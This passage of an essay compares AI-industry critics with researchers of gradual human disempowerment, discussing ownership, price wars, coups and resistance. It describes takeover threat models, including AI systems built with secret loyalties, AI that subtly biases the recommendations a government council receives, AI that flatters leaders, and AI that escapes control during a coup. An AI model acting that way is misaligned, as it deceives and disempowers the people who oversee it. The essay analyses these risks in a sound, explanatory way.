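Safety researchers depend on the industry at least as much as its other critics do. Many work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The largest foundation in the field, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic.

OpenAI promised in 2023 to give a new safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, saying that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike's complaint resembles Whittaker's, although the two have very different ideas about which AI risks matter most.

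Some of the critics have also accepted money from the industry. Data & Society started with support from Microsoft, and Birhane's laboratory has grants from organisations that eBay's founder set up. These donors no longer run the companies that the laboratory studies, which makes a conflict of interest less likely.

Independently funded evaluators still depend on AI companies for access to their models. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment from the companies for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to examine a model before release. A company that dislikes the results can refuse METR access to its next model.

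## Whether power passes to AI systems or to the people who own them

People still decide who may examine AI companies' systems, so the companies can turn away an outside evaluator. Critics of the industry, such as Gebru and the AI Now Institute, worry about how those people use their control, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that the owners will eventually lose it too.

### Having control and being able to use it

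A useful definition of power is the ability to change an outcome by wanting a different one. Suppose a company would go bankrupt unless it replaced its 500 clerks with software, so it will replace them whatever its owner prefers. She signs the dismissal letters and gets richer from the savings, but by this definition she has no power over the dismissals.

Formal control does not guarantee power in this sense. The British king can legally refuse to approve a bill passed by Parliament, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and one who tried would probably lose the throne. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board could not enforce its decision without risking the loss of most of the staff, and Altman was back within five days.

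People also need to understand what they are controlling. A manager may be able to switch off a purchasing system, but if she does not know that it has begun to favour one supplier, she will leave it on.

### Owners with a better instrument

AI systems cannot legally own shares or receive dividends, so the obvious beneficiaries are the people who can. In Scientific American's *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, Joseph Jones argues that we should worry about who owns AI and how they use it, not the technology itself. His examples of software serving a company's purposes include insurers that monitor customers' sleep apnoea machines to refuse cover, and Facebook, which used AI to keep people on the site with provocative posts.

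In *The Enclosure of the Mind*, Timcke argues in Marxist terms that owners gain because AI separates knowledge from the people who have it and turns it into infrastructure that someone can own and charge for. A paralegal who knows land records well can take that knowledge to a new employer, but once a system has learned from her work, its owner can rent the same knowledge to every law firm in the country. Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, similarly argues that AI's effect on graduates depends on who takes the returns as well as on what the technology can do.

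Ownership also brings power over people. Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, describes a "radical republican" critique of capitalism, which holds that owners can control other people's labour and that everyone else has to work for owners in order to survive. Under full automation, owners would no longer direct anyone's work, but other people would still need income from them, or from a state that taxed them.

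That income could be generous. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, for that 1% to provide the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. This would not take long if AI made the economy double every few months. But the recipients would depend on donors who could stop giving.

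The cases of automated harm from the past decade mostly support Jones's view. Ministers and senior officials could have ended Australia's Robodebt scheme at any time, and Amazon could change how it scored delivery drivers. But these systems were fairly simple, so they are weak evidence of whether owners would keep control of AI that makes long chains of decisions by itself.

### A price war over who does the work

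Competition can take power away from a business owner even if her AI systems obey her perfectly. Suppose she sells a product for $100. It costs $90 to make with human staff and $60 with AI, but she likes her staff and keeps them. A rival then switches to AI and cuts its price to $80. If she still keeps her staff, she must either match that price and lose $10 on every unit or lose her customers.

| Situation | Price | Profit per unit with people | Profit per unit with AI |
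|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's cut | $100 | $10 | $40 |
| After the rival's cut | $80 | −$10 | $20 |
| After a longer price war | $62 | −$28 | $2 |

Nobody can order her to dismiss anyone. If she sells a million units a year and has $50 million in savings, she can keep her staff for five years, but then she loses both them and the company. If she switches to AI at a price of $80, she earns twice as much per unit as she did at the start. That gives her more power over anything money can buy, but she can no longer decide who does the work.

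Suppose she does switch, but keeps a few managers to check the AI's decisions, which adds $3 to the cost of each unit. She can easily afford them when the price is $80, but at $62 they turn a profit of $2 per unit into a loss of $1. Competition has made it unprofitable to employ the people who understood what the company was doing.

Factory owners faced the same pressure to buy power looms, but they kept control of production because they still chose what cloth to make and could see what the looms were doing. An owner who lets an AI system choose products, suppliers and prices hands over those decisions along with the work.

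If she had a monopoly, she could keep her staff indefinitely by giving up $30 a unit. That would be real power, provided she also held most of the votes. Otherwise a buyer could offer the other shareholders twice what their shares were worth under her, dismiss the staff and still make a large profit.

A law could require every company in the country to use human staff. All her domestic rivals would then have costs of $90, so she could keep her staff without losing money, but the legislature would now hold the power to decide. A foreign company could still use AI and sell at just over $60, so the government would need a tariff of about $30 to protect her.

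A cartel would give power to the owners, but they might not use it to protect their staff. If two companies both switched to AI and agreed to keep the price at $100, each would earn $40 a unit, instead of the $10 it would earn with human workers. Such agreements are illegal in most countries, and tempting to break. If each company sells a million units, one that secretly charges $99 and takes all of the other's customers raises its profit from $40 million to $78 million.

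### The landowners who missed the Industrial Revolution

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) thinks people would gradually lose their share of wealth, even if they owned the capital at first. He compares humans at the start of an AI economy to the European aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats controlled politics and owned most of the capital, which factories and railways needed in large amounts. Yet within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, even in countries that had no revolution.

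During the Industrial Revolution, landlords' wealth was in land, while the fastest growth was in new industries. Landlords had little chance to buy into these industries because many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landlords also knew what a field would yield, so they could set a farmer's rent high enough to take nearly all the surplus. They didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit. Millidge expects AI systems to keep some of the gains from their work for similar reasons, and to invest them. He adds that shareholders already struggle to control managers, who know more about the company, and that AI managers would be faster and harder to follow.

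Millidge also argues that the original owners' share must shrink towards zero if even 1% of the value leaks to newcomers. This is true, but the size of the leak matters enormously. Suppose the original owners start with everything and lose a fraction k of the growth on their capital each time the economy doubles. After n doublings their share is:

S = (1 − k/2)ⁿ

With a leak of 1%, their share halves after about 138 doublings of the economy, which by then would have grown by a factor of more than 10⁴¹. With a leak of 50%, which is closer to Millidge's guess about real economies, their share falls to 42% after three doublings and 6% after ten.

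The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were also human. For AI systems to take their place, they would have to accumulate wealth that no person could claim, which the law does not currently allow. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, note that Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires directors to be human. They propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate that let it sign contracts and spend the company's money. This would make it easier to hold someone liable when AI causes harm. But Arbel and colleagues expect such a company's goals to generally match those of its AI managers, so the owners could have a legal claim to everything but little influence over what the company did.

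On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average. Others replied that most noble families had lost their position, many through war or revolution. Britain's surviving aristocrats illustrate both points. The Duke of Westminster is one of the country's richest men because his ancestors' fields became part of central London, but the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911.

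A better objection from the same discussion is that the aristocrats had no loyal industrialists. If owners had AI systems that were fully loyal and as capable as any others, the leak would be close to zero, because the owners would be like aristocrats who held 60% of the capital and also had 60% of the industrialists working for them. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a similar argument that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return and shares of wealth stay roughly fixed.

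Not everyone can buy the same assets. *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that an American could not invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI through a retirement account, while the Sultan of Oman could buy in. This is better evidence that a few people will pull ahead of the rest than that AI will pull ahead of everyone.

### Coups with an AI workforce

Owners might also lose out to someone who seizes power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, fear that a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a government. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, lists heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters in its summary.

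Like Kulveit and colleagues, they stress that even dictators depend on other people. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to the parliament were reluctant to use force, and lawmakers voted down martial law within hours. AI systems that obeyed only the president would have carried out his orders. Employees have similar leverage inside companies. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research in 2023, the staff's threat to leave over Sam Altman's firing would have been much weaker, and the board might have won.

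Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make coups easier. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them alone, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development and hacking. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, adds that a secret loyalty could spread from one generation of AI to the next and so reach an army that had never agreed to it. She also notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A project of that size has to persuade its workers that it is at least acceptable, but would not need to if AI did the work.

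Hadshar imagines a company that gains control without a coup. It supplies the AI systems that draft a government council's proposals, evaluate them and decide what information the council's members receive. Each recommendation slightly favours the company, but too subtly for anyone else's AI to detect. The council keeps its formal control but no longer understands what it is approving.

These are forecasts, and the historical record gives some reason to doubt them. Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But South Korea's democracy survived partly because soldiers were reluctant to take part, so the record may be a poor guide to countries with automated armies.

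Someone who used AI systems to seize a government would not need to own much, and might well confiscate the shares of people who did, since he would control the government that enforces their property rights. He might not keep power for long, though. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to check on them, which would make it much easier for the systems to take over.

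### Corporations that nobody steers

Some writers doubt that owners have much power to lose. Leggett, in *Feeding the Beast*, argues that the market for corporate capital already works like a superintelligent machine with a single goal, the highest possible return. Shareholders risk only the money they put in, so most care only about returns and finance the most profitable companies. The law makes managers put shareholders first, so anyone "from shop floor to CEO" who pursues another goal may lose their job. Competition then removes companies that are less ruthless. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* made a similar argument years earlier.

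Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, extends the comparison to governments. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that people built for their own benefit, and that have made people richer, healthier and safer. But they are so powerful, he says, that nobody can be sure they are still under human control. He considers them machine-like because the same design works almost anywhere, whoever staffs it, as the prosperity of both Denmark and South Korea suggests. He calls their rise "the First Singularity". States and corporations have always depended on people to some extent, and he fears that AI could end that dependence.

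Leggett overstates how much the law constrains managers. American courts rarely overrule ordinary business decisions, and the Supreme Court noted in 2014 that companies need not pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Some owners also clearly control what their companies do. Meta's virtual reality division has lost more than $60 billion since 2020. Many shareholders complained, but Mark Zuckerberg kept funding it because he holds most of the votes.

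However, he could afford those losses because Meta's advertising business is so profitable. A supermarket chain with a 2% margin could not have done the same. Leggett's account therefore fits companies with many small shareholders and strong competitors much better than it fits the largest AI companies.

Corporations also still consist of people, who can leak documents, resign or refuse an order. If AI replaced them, Leggett's machine would become more ruthless, and his argument would then be largely the same as that of Kulveit and colleagues.

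### Whether owners could stop in time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson objects that owners who could see they were about to lose control would probably try to prevent it. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but doubts that everyone would unless the AI systems had the wrong goals. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to owners of capital, who are human. If they did earn wages, competition between copies would push their pay down to the cost of running them, so they could not save, and governments could tax anything left over.

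Davidson also thinks that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China could coordinate. They would have honest AI advisers to warn them, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He adds that handing decisions to AI can increase a person's control, because a more competent adviser that understands the person's goals may get them more of what they want. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

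Kulveit replied that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that formal rights can become empty. British customs officers, for example, still collect revenue in the king's name, but he no longer decides how to spend it. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge merely approve what the systems decide. If the systems instead served one president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials would not notice this and change the systems' goals.

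Another reader objected to the comparison with the monarchy because British kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament beheaded Charles I and replaced James II, and later kings knew what could happen to them. This is a good objection, since the history of the monarchy shows that formal control can outlast power, but not that rulers give up power without noticing.

One of Kulveit's co-authors gave reasons leaders might knowingly give up control. Some might accept a deal in which they were rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI did as it pleased afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, who would need to keep up in the short term to have any influence later. Leaders could also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating. Other people pointed out that leaders already often choose bad advisers, and might prefer an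 AI that flatters them.

Davidson supplied one of the better counterarguments to his own position. Before two countries could trust each other's AI systems to keep an agreement, each would want its own AI to inspect the other's code and training data, but neither would allow an inspection that might expose its secrets to a rival. He found the case against his position more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought it unlikely.

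Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit's scenario assumes AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Davidson sometimes imagines an AI that also tells its owner unwelcome truths and looks after the owner's long-term interests. Companies could build the first kind but have little commercial reason to build the second.

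Past experience only partly supports the idea that good advice would be enough. Governments have had sound scientific advice on climate change since at least 1990, yet global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since then. Governments did much better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which only a few companies made and which soon had substitutes. AI also has few producers, but restraint would be expensive, as it is with climate change, so Davidson seems too confident in coordination.

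### Observations that would separate the positions

Researchers could test these claims well before anyone had lost control for good:

- They could ask a company to take back a decision it has delegated to AI, such as setting prices, and measure what this costs. If it is cheap, the owners still have power. If nobody is left who knows how to do the job, they have lost it, whatever their contracts say.
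- They could follow the profits until they reach a person. Dividends and share sales would support Jones. Money that AI systems kept reinvesting, with no payment to anyone, would support Millidge.
- They could compare companies that face the same competitors but have different owners. If a founder with most of the votes behaves just like a board that answers to thousands of small shareholders, Leggett is right that owners hardly matter.
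- They could count how many people would have to cooperate in an extreme order, such as sending troops into a parliament. A number that fell towards one would support Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several other measures, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. The last measure could be misleading, because an AI system might make every decision in a company whose owner could still easily reverse any of them.

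For now, the visible evidence mostly favours Jones. Identifiable people receive the profits from AI, and human directors can still dismiss managers and withdraw products. But this evidence would look much the same in the early stages of what Kulveit and Millidge predict, because a company can report its profits without revealing how hard it would be to operate without AI.

### Spreading ownership

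Preventing concentrated power and preventing loss of control to AI can call for opposite policies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control it as separate dangers. It recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would make it harder for one person to seize power.

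They could also intensify the price war. A monopolist can afford to keep staff who check what its AI is doing, while ten competitors may each have to dismiss theirs. Two companies can also agree on a limit more easily than twenty can. Davidson acknowledges that concentrated power would make coordination easier, although he considers concentration one of the main dangers.

The conflict is less severe if governments give every citizen shares in an existing AI company instead of creating more companies, because this distributes the company's income without adding a competitor. Davidson suggests that a state could tax AI, give everyone the proceeds to invest, and let them spend only the returns. But small shareholders rarely have much influence. In November 2025 Norway's oil fund, one of the largest investors in the world, voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk that could be worth $1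 trillion, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor.

Governments could also allow many companies to compete but require all of them to employ people who can understand and reverse certain decisions. No company would then lose business by paying these employees, except to rivals in countries without such a rule.

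## Different assumptions about capability, resistance and who counts as humanity

Many critics of the AI industry expected AI to be an expensive disappointment. If they were right, shares in an AI company, or a law that keeps people in charge of its systems, would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will be capable, because institutions can do without people only if machines can do people's work. The two groups also disagree about how hard people will resist and whose losses count.

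### AI that does not work

In 2022 the computer scientist Deborah Raji and three colleagues argued in "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" that people debating AI ethics asked whether a hiring or policing tool was fair but took for granted that it worked, when often it didn't. Some tools attempted the impossible, such as recognising criminals by their faces. Others had design faults, broke down in real use or did less than the seller claimed. One example is a system meant to warn hospital doctors of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital, although it raised the alarm for nearly a fifth of all patients.

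This argument has a practical advantage. Consumer protection and product liability law already cover goods that don't do what the seller promised, so regulators could act against such tools without settling what algorithmic fairness means.

The AI Now Institute was just as doubtful about the industry's finances. Its June 2025 report *Artificial Power* stated that "No profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon" and called the market a bubble. OpenAI had lost $5 billion, and Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, similarly cited narrow models and disappointing revenues as evidence against predictions of extinction.

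The claim about profit soon looked wrong. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to the securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). It made an operating profit in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, about 3% of revenue. Its third-quarter net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. Customers would be unlikely to pay so much for something that rarely worked.

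The claim about a bubble has held up better. In the same filing, the company disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can afford this only if it keeps growing quickly, and even a very useful technology can ruin its investors.

AI's abilities have also improved faster than its critics expected. METR measures the length of task, usually in software, that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. METR's report of 20 November 2026 on models' ability to do AI research found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours,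 or nearly seven working weeks. Somebody still needs to check the work of a model that fails half the time, but checking is much faster when the task has a clear right answer.

Recent AI proofs in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine what people have already written, since nobody had published these proofs before. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin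 your career?* (September 2026).

*Artificial Power* also called language models' tendency to invent facts an "intractable" problem. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on 4%. The problem is still serious in some of the best models, but developers can evidently reduce it a great deal.

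### Heidy Khlaaf and the evidence for extinction

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, made a more careful objection in November 2026. According to the institute, she distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and pointed to the established field of risk assessment. Warnings had become more urgent by then. Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

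Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear reactor failing by combining estimated failure rates for its parts. Nobody can do this for superintelligence, because it has no record of failures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the danger at 10% to 20%, but also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The same article notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of making humanity lose control, so the argument is about systems that do not exist yet.

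Khlaaf is right that these probabilities are not measurements, but risk assessment normally puts the burden of proof on the builder. The American nuclear regulator's goal is less than one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and it would not license a plant whose designers had no idea how often this would happen. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) offers a similar hypothetical, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Khlaaf's standard therefore counts against both confident predictions of extinction and building such systems before anyone can show that they are safe.

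### Which arguments survive

The critics' arguments that depend on AI being weak are mostly the ones that dismiss it. If AI can do the work, employers who cite it when they cut jobs are not necessarily making excuses, and talk of superintelligence is not just hype. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, prefers to judge AI by what it can do now and how people use it, not by how they imagine using it someday. This is a sensible rule for a technology that changes slowly, but an assessment of AI made this way in early 2025 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2026.

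Raji and colleagues' legal remedy, product liability, also becomes less useful as AI improves. It covers defects, and software that correctly predicts the lowest wage a nurse will accept is not defective.

Arguments about ownership, secrecy and due process do not depend on AI working badly. A welfare agency with very accurate software could still refuse to explain its decisions, and an excellent system gives the company that controls it more power than a mediocre one would. The AI Now Institute says that its case against the industry's plans holds whether or not the technology works well. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, does not assume that AI is weak either. The group takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that AGI gets too much attention when highly capable models already need governing.

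Gradual disempowerment in its full form requires highly capable AI. If AI stopped improving, economies and states would still need most people. But institutions sometimes replace people with systems that do the job worse. Indiana used its automated welfare system for three years, although it served claimants worse than caseworkers had, because the claimants suffered most from its mistakes. People with little influence could therefore lose human help long before AI is good enough to replace a surgeon or a general.

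### Fast progress and slow adoption

AI could also improve quickly while the rest of society changes slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, defended this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects depend on how people adopt it. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

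Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion, and Jotwell explains these stages with an example from law. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to any effect on society. Many readers took this as a claim that AI is weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that anyone who had accepted their thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it.

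The latest version of this argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, takes a higher view of AI's capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect them to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they still think people and organisations will change too slowly for society to keep pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and six years of trials. Making discovery ten times faster would cut the total from ten years to 6.4, and even instant discovery would leave six years of trials. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want to find ways to speed up the trials.

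Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents conduct research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The proofs in mathematics fit this view well, because a computer can check a proof. METR's November report fits it less well, since it found that models are also getting better at work that is hard to score.

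Some people dislike the word "normal" however Narayanan and Kapoor define it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that adoption can be slow but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. The education writer Audrey Watters also rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), where she draws attention to its rhetorical effect.

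Slow adoption of AI is compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could also take decades. The two positions differ over what people will do at work once AI is everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing part of their jobs controlling AI, while Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that pay for close control to be at a competitive disadvantage.

Both could be right about different industries. An airline that lets unsupervised software cause a crash may lose its licence and its customers, so controlling the software is worth the expense. A company that uses AI to write adverts has much less to lose. The experiments on human oversight also suggest that people given the job of controlling AI may not be able to do it.

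Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to predict what happens after the world they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial society but could not have foreseen computers. The final stages of gradual disempowerment might come after the period their essay covers, so it gives little reason to rule them out.

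### Jedlička on conflict and resistance

A slow transition gives people more time to organise against it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that theories of gradual catastrophe mostly ignore this. He says that both Kulveit's paper and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk hypothesis include only positive feedback, which amplifies a change, as when money buys policies that make more money. In his view, they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does, and so they describe a society that slides towards disaster while people look on.

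Jedlička first argues that people respond to what they think is happening. If customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them.

People can also turn such beliefs into organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. He adds that AI threatens many highly skilled people, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs depend on the industry.

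Personal relationships with AI could strengthen both camps. Jedlička cites a 2026 study in which children formed strong bonds within days with home robots that could not speak. People who grow up with such companions might defend them politically. Others might rebel because they feel that AI watches them and tells them what to do.

He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tighter control of AI and public debate. Kulveit and colleagues fear that disempowerment would be global and permanent, but these differences make him doubt it.

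Jedlička's term "social singularity" refers to a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, perhaps before anyone has built it. A prediction of disempowerment could then defeat itself by leading people to prevent that outcome. One of Kulveit's co-authors seems to be trying to prevent disempowerment. In January 2026, he called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI (*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Imagining the Digital Future, 2026).

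The events of 2026 support Jedlička's expectation of conflict. Axios reported in September that Americans were growing more negative about AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream topic. It also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. The AI Now Institute says that Americans voted down data centres in the November elections. New York City's mayor supports a major expansion of the state's moratorium on building them.

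### How competition could defeat resistance

*Gradual Disempowerment* discusses resistance more than Jedlička suggests. Kulveit and colleagues consider strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and propose cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous. They expect these checks to weaken as AI takes over people's work, and add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it has any effect.

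They would answer Jedlička mainly by pointing to competition. If one country gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least. The more a restriction costs, the more companies gain by evading it. They quote MacInnes and colleagues' study of competition between states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". This is a kind of determinism, but it comes from rivalry between people rather than from any inner logic of technology.

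Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops shows how both arguments can be partly right. Public opposition has kept most of these crops out of European fields for more than two decades, although American farmers adopted them quickly. But Europe imports millions of tonnes of soya for animal feed, most of it genetically modified. The opposition had lasting local success without stopping the technology elsewhere or ending Europe's dependence on it. Similarly, a moratorium on data centres in New York could protect residents from higher electricity bills while companies build in Pennsylvania.

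The history of machine-breaking is also mixed. Britain sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers, made machine-breaking punishable by death, and went on mechanising. The farm labourers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale after the Swing Riots. Farmers had less to gain from the machines because labour was cheap, which fits Kulveit's view that resistance works best when it requires little sacrifice.

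A crude model helps to show when resistance might be strongest. Let x be the share of work that AI does. Suppose that people's motive to resist grows in proportion to x, because more of them have lost something, while the leverage they get from their work shrinks in proportion to 1 − x. The strength of their resistance is then:

R = x(1 − x)

R is 0.09 when AI does 10% of the work, rises to 0.25 at 50%, and falls back to 0.09 at 90%. People would have the best chance of winning lasting protections somewhere between those extremes, when AI does some of the work but still depends on people for the rest. Hollywood writers, for example, won limits on AI in 2023 because the studios could not yet make films without them.

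The model leaves out votes, which people keep when they lose their jobs. If votes remained effective, resistance could keep growing with x, and Jedlička's case would be much stronger. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would remain effective, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect an election.

Jedlička gives good reasons to expect strikes, bans and possibly violence where *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a fairly smooth decline. He does not show that the people resisting would win, and he doesn't claim to. He accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power, that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest, and that people could still lose control permanently.

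One way to test the two views would be to track whether restrictions on AI last after a neighbouring country or state declines to adopt them. If most survive for a decade, competition is weaker than Kulveit and colleagues believe. If legislators keep repealing them to win back investment, the negative feedback Jedlička describes is too weak to matter much.

### Aligned with whom

Both sides of the argument about resistance tend to speak of "people" as though they all had the same things to lose. Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with human interests, and in a footnote they set aside whether those institutions are just. Critics of the industry would ask which humans' interests the institutions are aligned with.

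The paper judges alignment by how well a system satisfies human wants, but it does not explain how to combine different people's wants. The method matters because elections give each voter equal weight, while markets give more weight to people who spend more. According to the World Inequality Report 2022, the richest tenth of the world's people received 52% of global income and the poorest half received 8.5%, so the average person in the richest tenth had about thirty times the income of the average person in the poorest half. If we use purchases to measure how well the economy satisfies human wants, we mostly measure how well it satisfies the rich.

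*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the Indigenous peoples of North America as an analogy for what could happen to everyone. But these peoples lost most of their land and power to states and markets run by other humans. AI could disempower them further, and returning to the institutions of 2020 would not restore what they had already lost. Data workers in Nairobi also have far less power to lose than most citizens of rich democracies.

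The premise is still defensible, because Kulveit and colleagues need it only to show that people have something to lose. The share of humanity in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth. Institutions that were completely indifferent to human welfare would probably not have achieved that. An economy can be very unjust and still produce food for eight billion people, partly because it needs their labor and they have money to spend.

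The choice between humanity and particular groups changes what counts as a catastrophe. Imagine that we could measure everyone's influence over the future as a percentage:

| Situation | Owners of AI | Everyone else | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| After owners take power | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| After owners lose control | 10% | 5% | 85% |

Someone who considers only humanity's total influence sees no loss when the owners take power, because people still have 100% of it. For them, the catastrophe comes later, when the total falls to 15%. Someone who considers only people without shares in AI sees the catastrophe in the first change, which cuts that group's influence from 40% to 5%, while the second change doesn't reduce it further.

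Few people hold either view strictly. Kulveit and colleagues would also object to the first change, since it would leave most people's wants unsatisfied. The critics also have reason to care about the second. Human owners can die, quarrel or lose a revolution, so people with 5% of the influence have some hope of recovering the rest. They might have none against AI systems that don't age and don't depend on people.

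Looking only at particular groups can also hide a loss that everyone shares. A bias audit compares how software treats, for example, Black and white patients. If a hospital replaced all its doctors with an AI system that no patient could question, the audit might show no difference between the groups, even though every patient had lost the chance to argue with a doctor.

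## What each group wants done, and where they have joined forces

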